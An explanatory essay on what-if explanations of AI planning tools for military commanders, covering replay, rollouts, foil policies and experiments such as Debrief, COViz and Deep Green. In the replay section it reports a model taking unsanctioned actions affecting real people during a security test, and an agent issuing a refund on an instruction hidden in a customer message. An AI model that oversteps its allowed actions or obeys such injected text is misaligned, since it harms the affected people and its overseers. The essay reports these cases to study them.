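# What-if explanations of an AI system's objectives and operators' trust

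## What a commander asks when asking "what if"

A what-if explanation of an AI system answers a question about what would happen, or what the system would do, if some stated condition were different. People can ask such questions of any system that recommends or carries out plans, from route-finding software to the planning tools that armed forces are now testing. The operator is the person who asks the question, supervises the system and decides whether to follow it. A commander is an operator who has authority over a mission and is responsible for the result, even when software proposed the plan.

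Engineers have several ways to answer a what-if question. They can replay a recorded decision with one input altered, simulate the future that another plan would lead to, or split the predicted value of a plan into the parts that come from each goal. These methods all address the same practical problem, which is that a bare recommendation gives the commander little to check, and a bad plan can look as tidy on the screen as a good one. What-if answers might show whether the software has accounted for the things the commander cares about, or they might only be persuasive. A system's answers could match the process behind its decisions yet fail to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, or they could help people do so without matching that process.

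### A convoy and two roads

Suppose a relief convoy must reach a cut-off town. The valley road takes 4 hours, or 10 if its bridge is closed, which has a probability of 0.1. The hill road takes 6 hours and has a 0.25 chance of losing one vehicle. An AI planning aid (software that proposes a plan for a given situation) scores each trip at 100 points for delivery, minus 5 per hour and 20 per vehicle lost.

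That score is the system's objective. An objective is what the builders made or trained the system to achieve, and it often takes this form, a reward that adds up several weighted goals. The valley trip lasts 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 hours on average, so the sums are:

- Valley: 100 − 5 × 4.6 = 77
- Hill: 100 − 5 × 6 − 20 × 0.25 = 65

The system recommends the valley.

The scores of 77 and 65 are averages, though, and no single convoy will receive either. A valley trip scores 80, or 50 if the bridge is closed. A hill trip scores 70, or 50 if a vehicle is lost. If the two risks are independent, the hill road would do better on 7.5 percent of days, when the bridge is closed and no vehicle would be lost in the hills. One ten-hour trip up the valley is therefore not enough to show a commander that the advice was bad.

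A policy is the rule, written or learned, that the system uses to choose an action in each situation. The convoy system's policy is short enough to write down: calculate the expected score of each road and take the road with the higher score. A neural network trained on thousands of past convoys would also be a policy, but nobody could work out its rule by inspecting the network.

A forward model is a simulator or learned model that predicts the situation that results from taking an action in a given situation. For example, given the situation "convoy at the depot, bridge open" and the action "take the valley road", it returns "convoy in the town, 4 hours later".

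A rollout is one simulated future, made by running a policy step by step through a forward model. In one rollout, the convoy sets off up the valley, meets a closed bridge and arrives after 10 hours. About a hundred out of a thousand valley rollouts turn out this way, and the average score is near 77.

Trust is the operator's belief that the system will serve the mission well when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would have consequences. Reliance is whether the operator follows the system's advice. Trust and reliance often occur together, but a commander with no time to think may follow advice without much trusting the system, and one who trusts it completely may still take the hill road against its advice on orders from above. An operator's trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is in each situation, so more trust is not always better.

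### Where staffs already ask

Military planners asked what-if questions long before they had software to help answer them. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes the US Army's seven-step procedure. A staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action (candidate plans), wargames them, compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one and writes the orders. To wargame a plan, the staff plays it through in sequence against what the enemy is able to do and tracks what it would mean for civilians in the area. If this exposes a weakness, the staff alters the plan and plays it through again. The officers are doing the job of a forward model, and each play-through is a rollout.

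Planners ask some what-if questions in advance and write the answers into the plan. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) quotes Army doctrine, which calls these answers branches and sequels. A branch is a contingency option that planners build into the base plan for an event they anticipate, such as "If scouts report the bridge closed before departure, take the hill road." A sequel is the operation that follows from one possible outcome of the current one.

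Practice can fall short of this doctrine. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired Army major, draws on experience teaching the procedure to describe staffs that habitually produce one directed course of action and two throwaways. A commander learns almost nothing when the directed option beats a throwaway. The same applies to a planning aid, where 77 for the valley against 65 for the hill road is a good reason to take the valley only if the hill road is the best alternative.

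The procedure is also slow. It takes days or weeks, according to Kase and colleagues, and the plans rest on assumptions about terrain, weather and available forces that may be out of date by then. AI tools have made the clearest difference in speed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in DASH-2, a US Air Force experiment in matching aircraft and weapons to a list of targets, algorithms generated plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of the plans would have worked.

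The next round, DASH 3, went much better. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports the Air Force's initial results. The tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of those from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard. The gap is large, though the 97 percent figure covers only the best performers among the seven teams. The comparison may also understate how well people usually plan, because the scenario was of a kind that Air Force training does not usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

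An officer who spends 19 minutes building a plan learns along the way why the other routes fail, but an officer who receives a finished plan in under a minute does not. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them raised Nguyen's trust in the system. That added trust may be justified, but someone still has to find what an 80% solution is missing, and asking "what if" is one way to look for it.

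*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) argues that people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. It recommends giving them before a decision on a recommended course of action, or afterwards in a review. The convoy commander can question the software at the depot and again once the trucks are home, but probably not while they are under fire.

### What a question can change, and what it can ask for

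McDowell and colleagues imagine a planning suite that staff could question and correct in ordinary language. Their examples suggest a useful way to sort what-if questions, by whether they change the situation, the action or the objective. Staff might report a new fact about the enemy (situation), tell the software to "approach from the opposite direction" (action), or raise the importance of capturing some asset relative to the danger to personnel (objective). The software would revise the plan in response to these instructions, whereas a what-if question makes the same kind of change provisionally and leaves the real plan alone.

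Whatever it changes, the question can ask what the world would do or what the system would do. For the convoy the combinations look like this:

| The question changes | What would the world do? | What would the system do? |
|---|---|---|
| The situation: "What if the bridge closes?" | A convoy on the valley road takes 10 hours and scores 50 | With the news before departure, it recommends the hill road, at 65 |
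| The action: "What if we take the other road?" | The trip takes 6 hours, with a 0.25 chance of losing a vehicle, and scores 65 on average | It has no say in the choice of road, but still advises on whatever comes next |
| The objective: "What if vehicles mattered more?" | Both roads behave exactly as before | With the penalty per vehicle doubled to 40, it still recommends the valley, 77 to 60 |

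The bridge question shows why the two columns should be kept separate. "What if the bridge closes?" has two correct answers: 65 if the news comes before the convoy sets out, and 50 if it comes when the convoy reaches the river. A tool that returns one number without stating which case it assumed will mislead somebody. A commander who doubts the estimated closure probability, *p* = 0.1, can ask about that instead. The valley's expected score is 80 − 30*p*, so the valley stays ahead until *p* reaches 0.5, and a modest error in the estimate wouldn't change the choice of route.

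Questions about the action can name an option that was never on the list. The system can answer "What if we wait for a scout to check the bridge?" only if its forward model includes scouts. The answer is easy to work out by hand. With a reliable report, the convoy would take the valley when the bridge is open and the hills when it is closed, for an average of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 65 = 78.5. That is 1.5 points better than leaving immediately. Each hour of delay loses 5 points, so waiting is worthwhile for up to 18 minutes.

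Changing the objective affects the recommendation surprisingly little. Suppose the commander suspects that the software picked the valley because it undervalues vehicles. Doubling the vehicle penalty only makes the hill road look worse, and even with no penalty the hill road would score just 70, so one question is enough to show that the suspicion was mistaken. Now suppose the town's hospital runs out of supplies in eight hours. The hill road always meets that deadline and the valley road misses it one time in ten, but no reweighting of hours and vehicles will make the software recommend the hill road, because the valley is better on average for both. Someone would have to add the deadline to the score, and the recommendation would change only if the bonus for arriving in time exceeded 120 points, which is more than the delivery itself is worth.

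The questions in the two columns require different parts of the system, and their answers can fail in different ways. Answering a question about the world requires the forward model, and the answer is only as good as that model. In DASH 3, the simulation could not fully represent weather, so human operators announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Without those announcements, there would have been no basis for answering "what if the airfield closes?" Answering a question about the system requires the policy, and the answer can correctly state what the software would recommend without showing whether the recommendation is good. Such an answer is still valuable because it helps the operator predict the software, and the National Academies committee counts predictability, along with understandability, as part of a system's transparency.

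The distinction is less clear when there is an enemy, because the world then contains another decision-maker. To answer "what if they defend the bridge?" a forward model needs some policy for the other side. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reported that the Air Force plans to use the same tools to explore courses of action for the "red", or enemy, side of its wargames as for its own. Eliahu Niewood, the official who described the plan, also warned that adversaries may think differently. If the red side were a copy of the blue planner, the model would give fluent answers about an opponent who does not exist. Kase and colleagues add that in war, unlike chess, the planner seldom has full knowledge of the present situation, which makes the risks and rewards of future actions hard to calculate. A real planner would seldom have a figure as exact as the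 0.1 in the convoy example.

### Asking why

Commanders also ask "why the valley road and not the hill road?" Questions of the form "why this and not that?" are contrastive, and the alternative they name or imply is called the foil. A footnote in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) distinguishes contrastive questions, which ask why the system did something, with a possible alternative for reference, from counterfactual questions, which ask hypothetically about something that was not done. "What if" questions are counterfactual.

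Winikoff's own software shows that "why" questions can be answered without simulating anything. It explains the actions of agents that use their beliefs and goals to choose among stored plans. In the running example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to why it fetched the card lists six factors, including that a colleague was out of the office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing someone else's, the answer includes only that it had a card and that it prefers using its own. Naming an alternative, or foil, removes the factors the two options share and leaves those that distinguish them. When the question names no foil, the software gathers the factors that matter for any alternative the agent could have taken.

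A what-if can answer a contrastive question when the system chooses by comparing expected scores, as the convoy system does. Simulating the hill road gives 65, so it is fair to report that the valley road won by 12 points. But suppose a second, cruder system takes whichever road is shorter on the map unless someone has reported a closure. If the valley road is shorter, this system recommends it too. An engineer could attach the same forward model to it, run the same simulation and show the commander the same 77 and 65. Those scores would be correct, but they would not be the reason for the recommendation.

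## Replaying a past decision under changed conditions

The score-based planning aid and the cruder one based on map distance both recommend the valley road, but an engineer can tell them apart by changing one input and running each again. If the estimated probability of a closed bridge rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the valley road's expected score drops to 62, below the hill road's 65, and the score-based aid switches to the hill road. The map-based aid still recommends the valley road because nobody has reported a closure.

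Replaying a past decision means restoring the situation in which a system made it, changing something, and letting the same decision process choose again. This requires a working copy of the system and a record of the information available to it at the time.

### A simulated pilot that re-ran its own decisions

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes an early and unusually complete version of this method. Johnson's program, Debrief, answered questions about TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated fighter aircraft in battlefield exercises. After a mission, a user could pick a statement from the simulated pilot's summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask for the reason. More than 6,000 of the pilot's rules fired in a typical run, so printing them out would not have helped much.

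Each time the pilot made a decision during the mission of a kind that developers had marked as explainable, Debrief stored the facts that had changed. When a user asked about a decision, Debrief used these records to rebuild the pilot's picture of the situation. It then ran the pilot's rules on that picture, disconnected from the flight simulator, to check that the pilot would choose weapons again. This check mattered because Debrief saved the situation only after the pilot had chosen, when the choice might already have altered some of the facts. If the decision did not recur, Debrief looked for a combination of facts from that situation and the preceding one that reproduced it.

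Next, Debrief deleted facts one at a time and ran the rules again after each deletion. If the pilot then acted differently, Debrief treated the fact as significant and recorded the new action. If the fact was an object with its own properties, such as the enemy aircraft, Debrief tested those properties the same way. For the weapons decision, Debrief ran seven simulations of altered situations, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which of its properties mattered. The conditions Debrief stored for the decision included that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and that the pilot had chosen an interception path. In slightly different circumstances, the pilot might have flown closer instead.

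Debrief kept the number of simulations down to seven, despite the many facts in the situation, by using a feature of Soar, the problem-solving architecture it shared with TacAir-Soar. Soar saves the result of each piece of problem-solving as a new rule, containing only the conditions on which the result depended. So after one successful replay, Debrief had a rule that amounted to "in any situation with these features, the pilot uses weapons". Deleting an irrelevant fact left those features in place, so Debrief could get the answer from the rule without another simulation. The rules also reduced the computation needed for later explanations, because if the pilot fired in a similar situation, Debrief had to simulate only the features that differed. Johnson reported faster explanations within a single mission, but left savings across missions to future experiments.

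Replay can expose errors that are hard to see from outside. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a simulated rifleman who never checks the rules of engagement before firing. Without replay, an observer would have to keep watching runs until the rifleman fired when the rules forbade it. With replay, the observer needs only one run in which he fired lawfully, and can repeat that decision without the permission to fire to see whether he still shoots.

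Replay's main strength is that it produces answers with the same software that made the decision. Core and colleagues point out that hand-written explanations can become wrong when a programmer changes the system and forgets to update them. Replay avoids this risk, although it needs the version of the system that made the original decision. However, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt note in *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006) that Debrief, which had direct access to the agent's reasoning, was tightly coupled to one kind of agent and slowed it down. They built a separate program that reconstructs the reasoning from outside, and accepted that it would be further removed from the agent's internals.

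According to Johnson, US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who evaluated Debrief found its explanations "extremely helpful" for validating the simulated pilot and building confidence in it. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the evaluations were meant to guide development and Johnson reports no test of whether the pilots got better at telling the agent's good decisions from its bad ones.

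### Answers from a log

Ten years later, the US Army training game Full Spectrum Command took a simpler approach. The player commands a light infantry company of about 120 soldiers in urban combat. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes the game. Core and colleagues, including van Lent, credit this work with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence".

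After a mission, the player could watch a recording, click on any friendly soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon: its mission, its progress, its organisation into squads, its strength and casualties, and its ammunition. The software answered by filling in sentence templates from a log of thousands or tens of thousands of events. Van Lent and colleagues took the idea of logging from Debrief, but their system ran no what-if simulations, so it could report that a squad was waiting to assault a building but not whether the squad would have waited if the building had been empty.

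Early versions also explained what squads and four-soldier fire teams were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep company commanders focused on their platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Players who only watched the soldiers move would have missed these faults, and removing the explanations hid the faults without correcting them. Avoiding confusion is a reasonable aim in training, but a commander who relied on such software in the field would want to see those explanations.

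Full Spectrum Command also could not answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" Its procedure for clearing a building listed the two steps in that order but did not include the purpose of either. Debrief's method of deleting facts and re-running the procedure would have shown when a platoon secures a perimeter, but not what the platoon gains by it. Van Lent and colleagues suggested having a planner derive the procedures from basic principles, so that the software could answer by retracing the derivation.

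### Factors that replay can miss

Removing one factor at a time works badly when either of two factors would have been enough to produce the decision. Suppose a planning aid recommends the hill road if the bridge is reported closed or the valley road is reported flooded, and it receives both reports. Removing either report alone leaves the recommendation unchanged.

| Reports left in the replay | Recommendation |
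|---|---|
| Bridge closed and road flooded (what happened) | Hill |
| Road flooded | Hill |
| Bridge closed | Hill |
| Neither | Valley |

Deleting either the bridge report or the flood report alone does not change the decision. A tool that tested only single deletions would indicate to the commander that neither report mattered, when together they were the whole reason for the decision. Testing pairs of factors solves this case, but the number of tests grows quickly. Twenty factors make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes.

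One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It adds the factors back in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. Whichever of the bridge and flood reports is added back first switches the recommendation to the hills, and the other then changes nothing, so each gets half the credit. That is better than zero, but the shares would be the same if the switch required both reports, so a commander who saw only the shares could not tell whether one report would have been enough.

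Deleting facts cannot reveal that a decision depended on the absence of a fact. For example, the map-based planning aid takes the valley because nobody has reported a closure. Debrief had the same weakness, since Soar could not always trace a result back to a missing condition. Johnson worked around this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown", which the program could find. The simulated pilot also sometimes worked out a deleted fact again, so Debrief had to check for this.

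Replay also doesn't show the consequences of a choice. Debrief stopped each simulation as soon as the pilot selected an action, so it could show that the pilot would have held fire against an unidentified aircraft, but predicting whether the pilot would then have been shot down requires a forward model.

### When the answer varies from run to run

Debrief could rely on the pilot's rules to give the same answer in the same situation. A language model, software that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually doesn't, because it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that even with the randomness set to zero, the output of models on shared servers can vary, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests. Debrief's check that the decision recurs then has no yes-or-no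 result, but replay can measure how often the decision recurs and how much that frequency shifts when something changes.

A model's answers to the same military question can vary widely between runs. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to recommend a state's next move in a range of crises, with five options from no escalation to nuclear use. They gave each model every prompt five times, shuffling the options each time. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a milder option in others. These models are no longer the newest, and their successors may be more consistent.

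Like Debrief, the experiment changed one fact at a time. When North Korea was the state seeking advice, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers on average, compared with 10 percent for the United States. The state's identity clearly affects the advice, though Jensen and colleagues note that some of the differences may be appropriate because states have different nuclear doctrines.

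*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of replay into a general method for finding out why a model did something odd. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function with two parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 runs, it reported that the function returned values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. An investigating language model then renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone, and the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 runs. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

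A drop from 26 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but a smaller change could be. If the true rate stays at one half, two batches of 30 runs will often differ by 10 or 20 percentage points, and a gap of up to about 25 points is unremarkable. With five runs in each batch, a gap of up to about 60 points is unremarkable. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as making no difference only if it moved by 15 or less. They also discarded about a tenth of the remaining cases because the edit had changed several things at once, and a similar share because the result did not hold up when a program made the described edit afresh. An investigation of 10 to 15 such experiments cost about two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study, so a staff could afford to test an important recommendation before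 acting on it.

Rare behaviour takes more runs to find. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. If every run carried the same risk, a single replay would show no such action about four times out of five, and an investigator would need 13 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one at least once.

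Asking the model is not a good substitute for replaying its decision. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Their replays could not match the incident perfectly, because the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which was false in the incident but true in the replays.

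Many language models now act in several steps, so replaying their decisions requires finding the step that mattered. Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, sends the money and writes a confirmation. Shah's software keeps the recorded steps up to a chosen point, reruns the agent from there many times, and counts the bad outcomes. Restarting from the lookup reduces them, but only because the agent also gets to make the refund decision again. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference, which here is the decision to refund rather than the payment. For failures that need two wrong steps together, the software estimates Shapley values. In a test on a small artificial process with known causes, much less messy than a real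 agent, it gave the two responsible steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step about zero, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies Debrief's delete-one-fact method to agents that search for documents. It removes one of the ten documents the agent saw at a given step, keeps everything before that step as recorded, and runs the agent from there. The paper attributes any difference from the original run to the missing document. This attribution is justified only if the agent would have repeated its original behavior with all ten documents in place, which Debrief checked first.

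Replaying a random process gives a single answer if the replay reuses the original random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) does this with a sampler that adds a random number *u* to the logarithm of each token's probability *p* and picks the token with the largest total, log *p* + *u*. To adapt the paper's example, suppose a model had a 0.6 chance of recommending the valley and a 0.4 chance of recommending the hills, and it chose the valley. New information then raises the valley's chance to 0.7. A run with new random numbers would still pick the hills 30 percent of the time, and the good news about the valley would then appear to have caused the switch. With the saved numbers, the model is certain to choose the valley again.

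Replaying a past decision with the same random numbers gives a single answer about what the system would have done under changed conditions. That answer depends partly on the design of the sampler, because another sampler with identical probabilities could give a different one. It is most useful to an investigator reconstructing one bad decision, and only if the system saved its random numbers at the time. A commander deciding whether to follow tomorrow's recommendation would find it more useful to know how often the system would choose each option.

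## Simulating what would follow from another course of action

A commander who is considering overruling the software and taking the hill road wants to know what would happen to the trucks. Finding out requires simulated trips, because replay stops once the system has chosen. In these simulations, a forward model predicts the consequence of each action, and a policy chooses every action after the first.

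### From one rollout to one answer

To answer "what if we take the hill road?", the software goes through these steps:

1. It copies the present situation, with the convoy at the depot and no news from the bridge.
2. It imposes the action in the question, the hill road, although the policy would have picked the valley.
3. It passes the situation and the action to the forward model, which returns the next situation. Where chance plays a part, the model draws at random, so the convoy loses a vehicle in about a quarter of the trips.
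4. It lets the policy pick the next action, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the convoy arrives or time runs out.
5. It scores the trip.

Step 4 is easy to overlook, but a simulated plan always includes a policy for whatever the plan leaves open. For example, the ten-hour figure for a valley trip with a closed bridge depends on what the drivers do at the river. Perhaps they wait for engineers to reopen the bridge. If they turned round and tried the hills instead, the trip time would change, and so would the valley's average score.

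Each rollout simulates one possible trip, so the software runs many and averages their scores. The convoy problem is small enough to solve exactly, but a plan with dozens of units and several days of weather has too many branches, so sampling is the only practical method.

Sampling also adds error. Suppose again that the chance of a closed bridge is 0.6, now because of rain, so the hill road averages 65 points and the valley road 62. A single valley trip in the rain scores either 80 or 50, with a standard deviation of 14.7, and a single hill trip scores either 70 or 50, with a standard deviation of 8.7. The standard error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, so with 100 rollouts per road the standard errors are 1.47 for the valley road and 0.87 for the hill road. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1.47² + 0.87²),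 or about 1.7.

The hill road's true lead is 3 points, so it will lead by between 0 and 6 in most batches of 100, and the valley will lead in a few.

| Rollouts per road | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the wrong road comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.4 | About 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1.7 | About 1 in 25 |
| 400 | 0.9 | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

100 rollouts are plenty in dry weather, when one plan leads by 12 points. The number a commander needs depends on how close the plans are, which nobody knows until some rollouts have finished. If a tool shows "65 against 62" without an error bar, the commander can't tell whether more rollouts are needed.

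Software can often reduce the noise by simulating both plans with the same random events, so that a storm hits both or neither. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, compared planning methods for air strikes this way, testing every trained planner on the same 200 randomly varied versions of each scenario. This method would not help with the convoy, because the bridge affects only one road and the risk to vehicles affects only the other.

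More rollouts also don't correct a wrong input. If the true chance that the bridge is closed is 0.45, the valley is the better road, at 66.5. If the model uses 0.6 instead, ten thousand rollouts will only give the wrong answer with a smaller error bar.

### Building a plan out of a question

People rarely ask about a complete plan. Someone who asks "Why not go through the hills?" specifies only the first move. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) propose a way to fill in the rest. Their method applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards.

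Their example is an agent that crosses a small grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. It loses if it steps into a trap or next to a monster, and it pays a small penalty for walking through forest. The agent works with coordinates and rewards, which would mean little to most users, so engineers first translate the situations it encounters. They train a set of classifiers that each answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent is next to a wall. A second translation gives the probability of each outcome of an action, such as reaching the goal or ending up beside the monster, and the developer labels each outcome good or bad. The agent still learns from the raw coordinates, so the translation doesn't change its behaviour. But explanations are limited to the concepts that have been built, so without one for "the hospital has run out of supplies", no explanation of the convoy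 can mention it.

The second step turns the question into a foil policy, which leans towards the user's alternative. In the grid, a user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. An agent of this kind has a Q-value for each action in each situation, which is the total future reward it predicts from taking that action, with later rewards usually counting for less. Van der Waa and colleagues add a bonus to the learned values:

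Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here *s* is a situation, *a* is an action, Q_t is the learned value, Q_I is the bonus for actions the user asked about, and Q_f is the value the foil policy uses. In dry weather, the convoy system has a Q_t of 77 for the valley and 65 for the hills. A bonus of 13 raises the hills to a Q_f of 78, so the foil policy takes the hill road.

To find the bonus, the software simulates the agent from the situation in question and adds an extra reward each time the agent takes the action the user named. The extra reward should cover what the agent gives up by not taking its preferred action, plus a small margin. (The published formula subtracts the two rewards in the opposite order, which would penalise the user's action whenever it earns less, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) The software multiplies this reward by a weight, exp(−(d/σ)²), where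 *d* is the distance from the situation the user asked about and σ is a setting. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of σ and almost zero at 3σ, so far enough from the starting point the foil policy is the same as the agent's own policy.

So the foil policy may not do exactly what the user asked. Suppose the simulated convoy sets off through the hills and meets a landslide, where pressing on would score 20 points less than turning back. A bonus of 13 is too small to make up the difference, so the convoy turns back. Van der Waa and colleagues intend this. They want the agent to be free to deviate when that scores better in the long run, and they want to simulate how it would actually behave, which they couldn't do if it had to follow the request exactly. Another setting controls how much future bonuses count. At zero, the foil policy takes the named action at every step near the starting point.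 Near one, it may do something else first if that creates more chances to take the named action later.

The strict setting seems better suited to a commander, who can order the convoy to take the hill road whether or not the software would choose it. The looser setting shows how the system would carry out a plan that it mildly favoured. Either can be useful, but the tool has to report where the simulated plan departed from the requested one. Otherwise the commander may think a score is for taking the hill road when the simulated convoy turned back.

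In the last step, the software simulates both policies, translates each path into concepts and outcomes, and reports the differences. It can list only the consequences unique to the agent's plan, or also include those unique to the foil. Both of the convoy's roads end with a delivery, so neither list would include it. The shorter list would mention the bridge but omit the risk to vehicles in the hills, which arises only under the foil, so the longer list is the fairer comparison.

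The simplest version of van der Waa and colleagues' method follows a single path, taking the most likely next situation at every step. This is quick, but it can badly distort a risky choice. In the rain, the most likely valley trip meets a closed bridge and scores 50, while the most likely hill trip loses no vehicle and scores 70. The commander would see a gap of 20 points, although the true average gap is 3. They also mention a fuller version that keeps the probabilities of the different paths, which is probably worth the extra computation for a commander.

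Van der Waa and colleagues also ran a pilot survey in which 82 people saw pairs of example explanations for the grid and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. Participants tended to prefer explanations of a whole strategy over explanations of a single action, perhaps because the best next step in the grid was usually obvious and explaining it may have seemed trivial. They also tended to prefer explanations with plenty of information over sparse ones, which is a little awkward for a method that uses contrasts to reduce information. The survey measured preferences and did not test whether participants could predict the agent or trusted it appropriately. The researchers left the link with trust to future work.

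### Forcing one action and watching what follows

A simpler design makes the agent take one different action and then lets it continue as usual. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested this design in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, using agents that drive a car on a simulated motorway. Their software, COViz, forces the agent to take its second-best action, runs the agent's own policy for seven more steps, and shows the result as a video in which a red outline moves away from the real car.

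The researchers trained three agents with different reward weights. One earned 8 points for driving in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for high speed. For each agent, COViz picked the four moments where the two futures ended in situations whose values, as estimated by the agent, differed most. After watching these moments, participants judged which of two rewards mattered more to the agent. Some saw videos of the two futures, some saw bar charts that divided each action's predicted value among the rewards, and some saw both. In the first study, a control group saw the agent drive with no explanation.

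| Explanation | Correct, study 1 (115 people) | Correct, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 31% | not included |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Bar charts of value | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination clearly beat either method alone in both studies, while the difference between videos and charts could easily be chance. Seeing what would have happened seems to help people much more when they also see how the outcome affects the agent's rewards. The scores for the single methods are low. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than random guessing, but guessing between two rewards would be right half the time, so this holds only if the questionnaire offered at least a third answer.

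People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to which ones worked. In the second study, where everyone tried all three kinds, 57 percent ranked the videos first and 53 percent ranked the combination last. Ratings of satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups in either study. This makes van der Waa and colleagues' preference survey weaker evidence of which format works best, since people may not learn the most from the format they like.

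Amitai and colleagues also found a weakness in forcing only one action. When they first chose moments by how much better the agent rated its best action than an alternative, the car usually went straight back to what it had been doing, so the two videos looked almost identical. A convoy forced to leave the depot by the hill road might likewise turn round at the first junction. The commander would then learn the effect of a short detour, although the question was about a different route. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions. The bonus in the foil policy serves a similar purpose because it lasts for several steps.

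### Deep Green

In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited bids for a system that would bring this kind of simulation into a military command post. It was called Deep Green, after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. According to AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, the program's manager, Colonel John Surdu, had served in an infantry brigade headquarters where events often overturned plans before anyone could carry them out. He wanted commanders to have options ready whichever way a battle went.

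Officers would sketch their plans on a screen and talk through them, and the software would turn the sketches into courses of action. A component called Blitzkrieg would then generate possible futures from every side's options. Surdu complained that most combat models were biased towards the middle of the range of outcomes. If two forces met, such a model would produce a spread of casualty figures, whereas Blitzkrieg was meant to produce different kinds of ending. One side might collapse quickly, or break off and leave the other to decide whether to pursue, or both might withdraw with heavy losses. Blitzkrieg would estimate how likely each ending was and continue the simulation from it.

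The number of possible futures grows quickly: if each side has three options and each pairing can end in three ways, there are 27 futures after one round and 729 after two. Crystal Ball, the component that controlled Blitzkrieg, was meant to keep this manageable. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* quotes DARPA's description, in which Crystal Ball uses reports from the current operation to update the likelihood of each future, drops those that have become very unlikely, and prompts the commander for new options where a likely future has too few. For the convoy, it would raise the probability of a closed bridge as the rain set in and prompt the commander to prepare for that future before the trucks reached the river. The commander could also explore the futures in what DARPA called "what-if" drills.

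DARPA's target for the first phase was to analyse three options for each side and report back in under 30 minutes. By the end of the third phase, the target was three minutes.

USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess* describes one attempt to save computing time. Unlike chess pieces, units in a battle move continuously, so there is no natural "next position" to simulate. Paul Cohen and Yu-Han Chang divided time into stretches during which the units' activities do not interfere with one another. The software could calculate each stretch directly and jump to the next moment when someone had to decide, without sampling everything in between. They tested the idea in a simple free-for-all computer game called Arena War. The human player typed in a plan and a guess about what the opponents would do, so the software's warnings could be no more reliable than that guess.

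The complete Deep Green system seems never to have been deployed. Surdu planned three phases of about a year each, followed by a handover to the Army. Defense Industry Daily lists two development contracts, $5.2 million for BAE Systems and $6.6 million for SAIC. Both covered work due to finish by the end of July 2009, about when the first phase would have ended. In their 2026 review of the field, Bagci and colleagues cite Deep Green as a concept, not as a system in use.

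### What today's planning tools simulate

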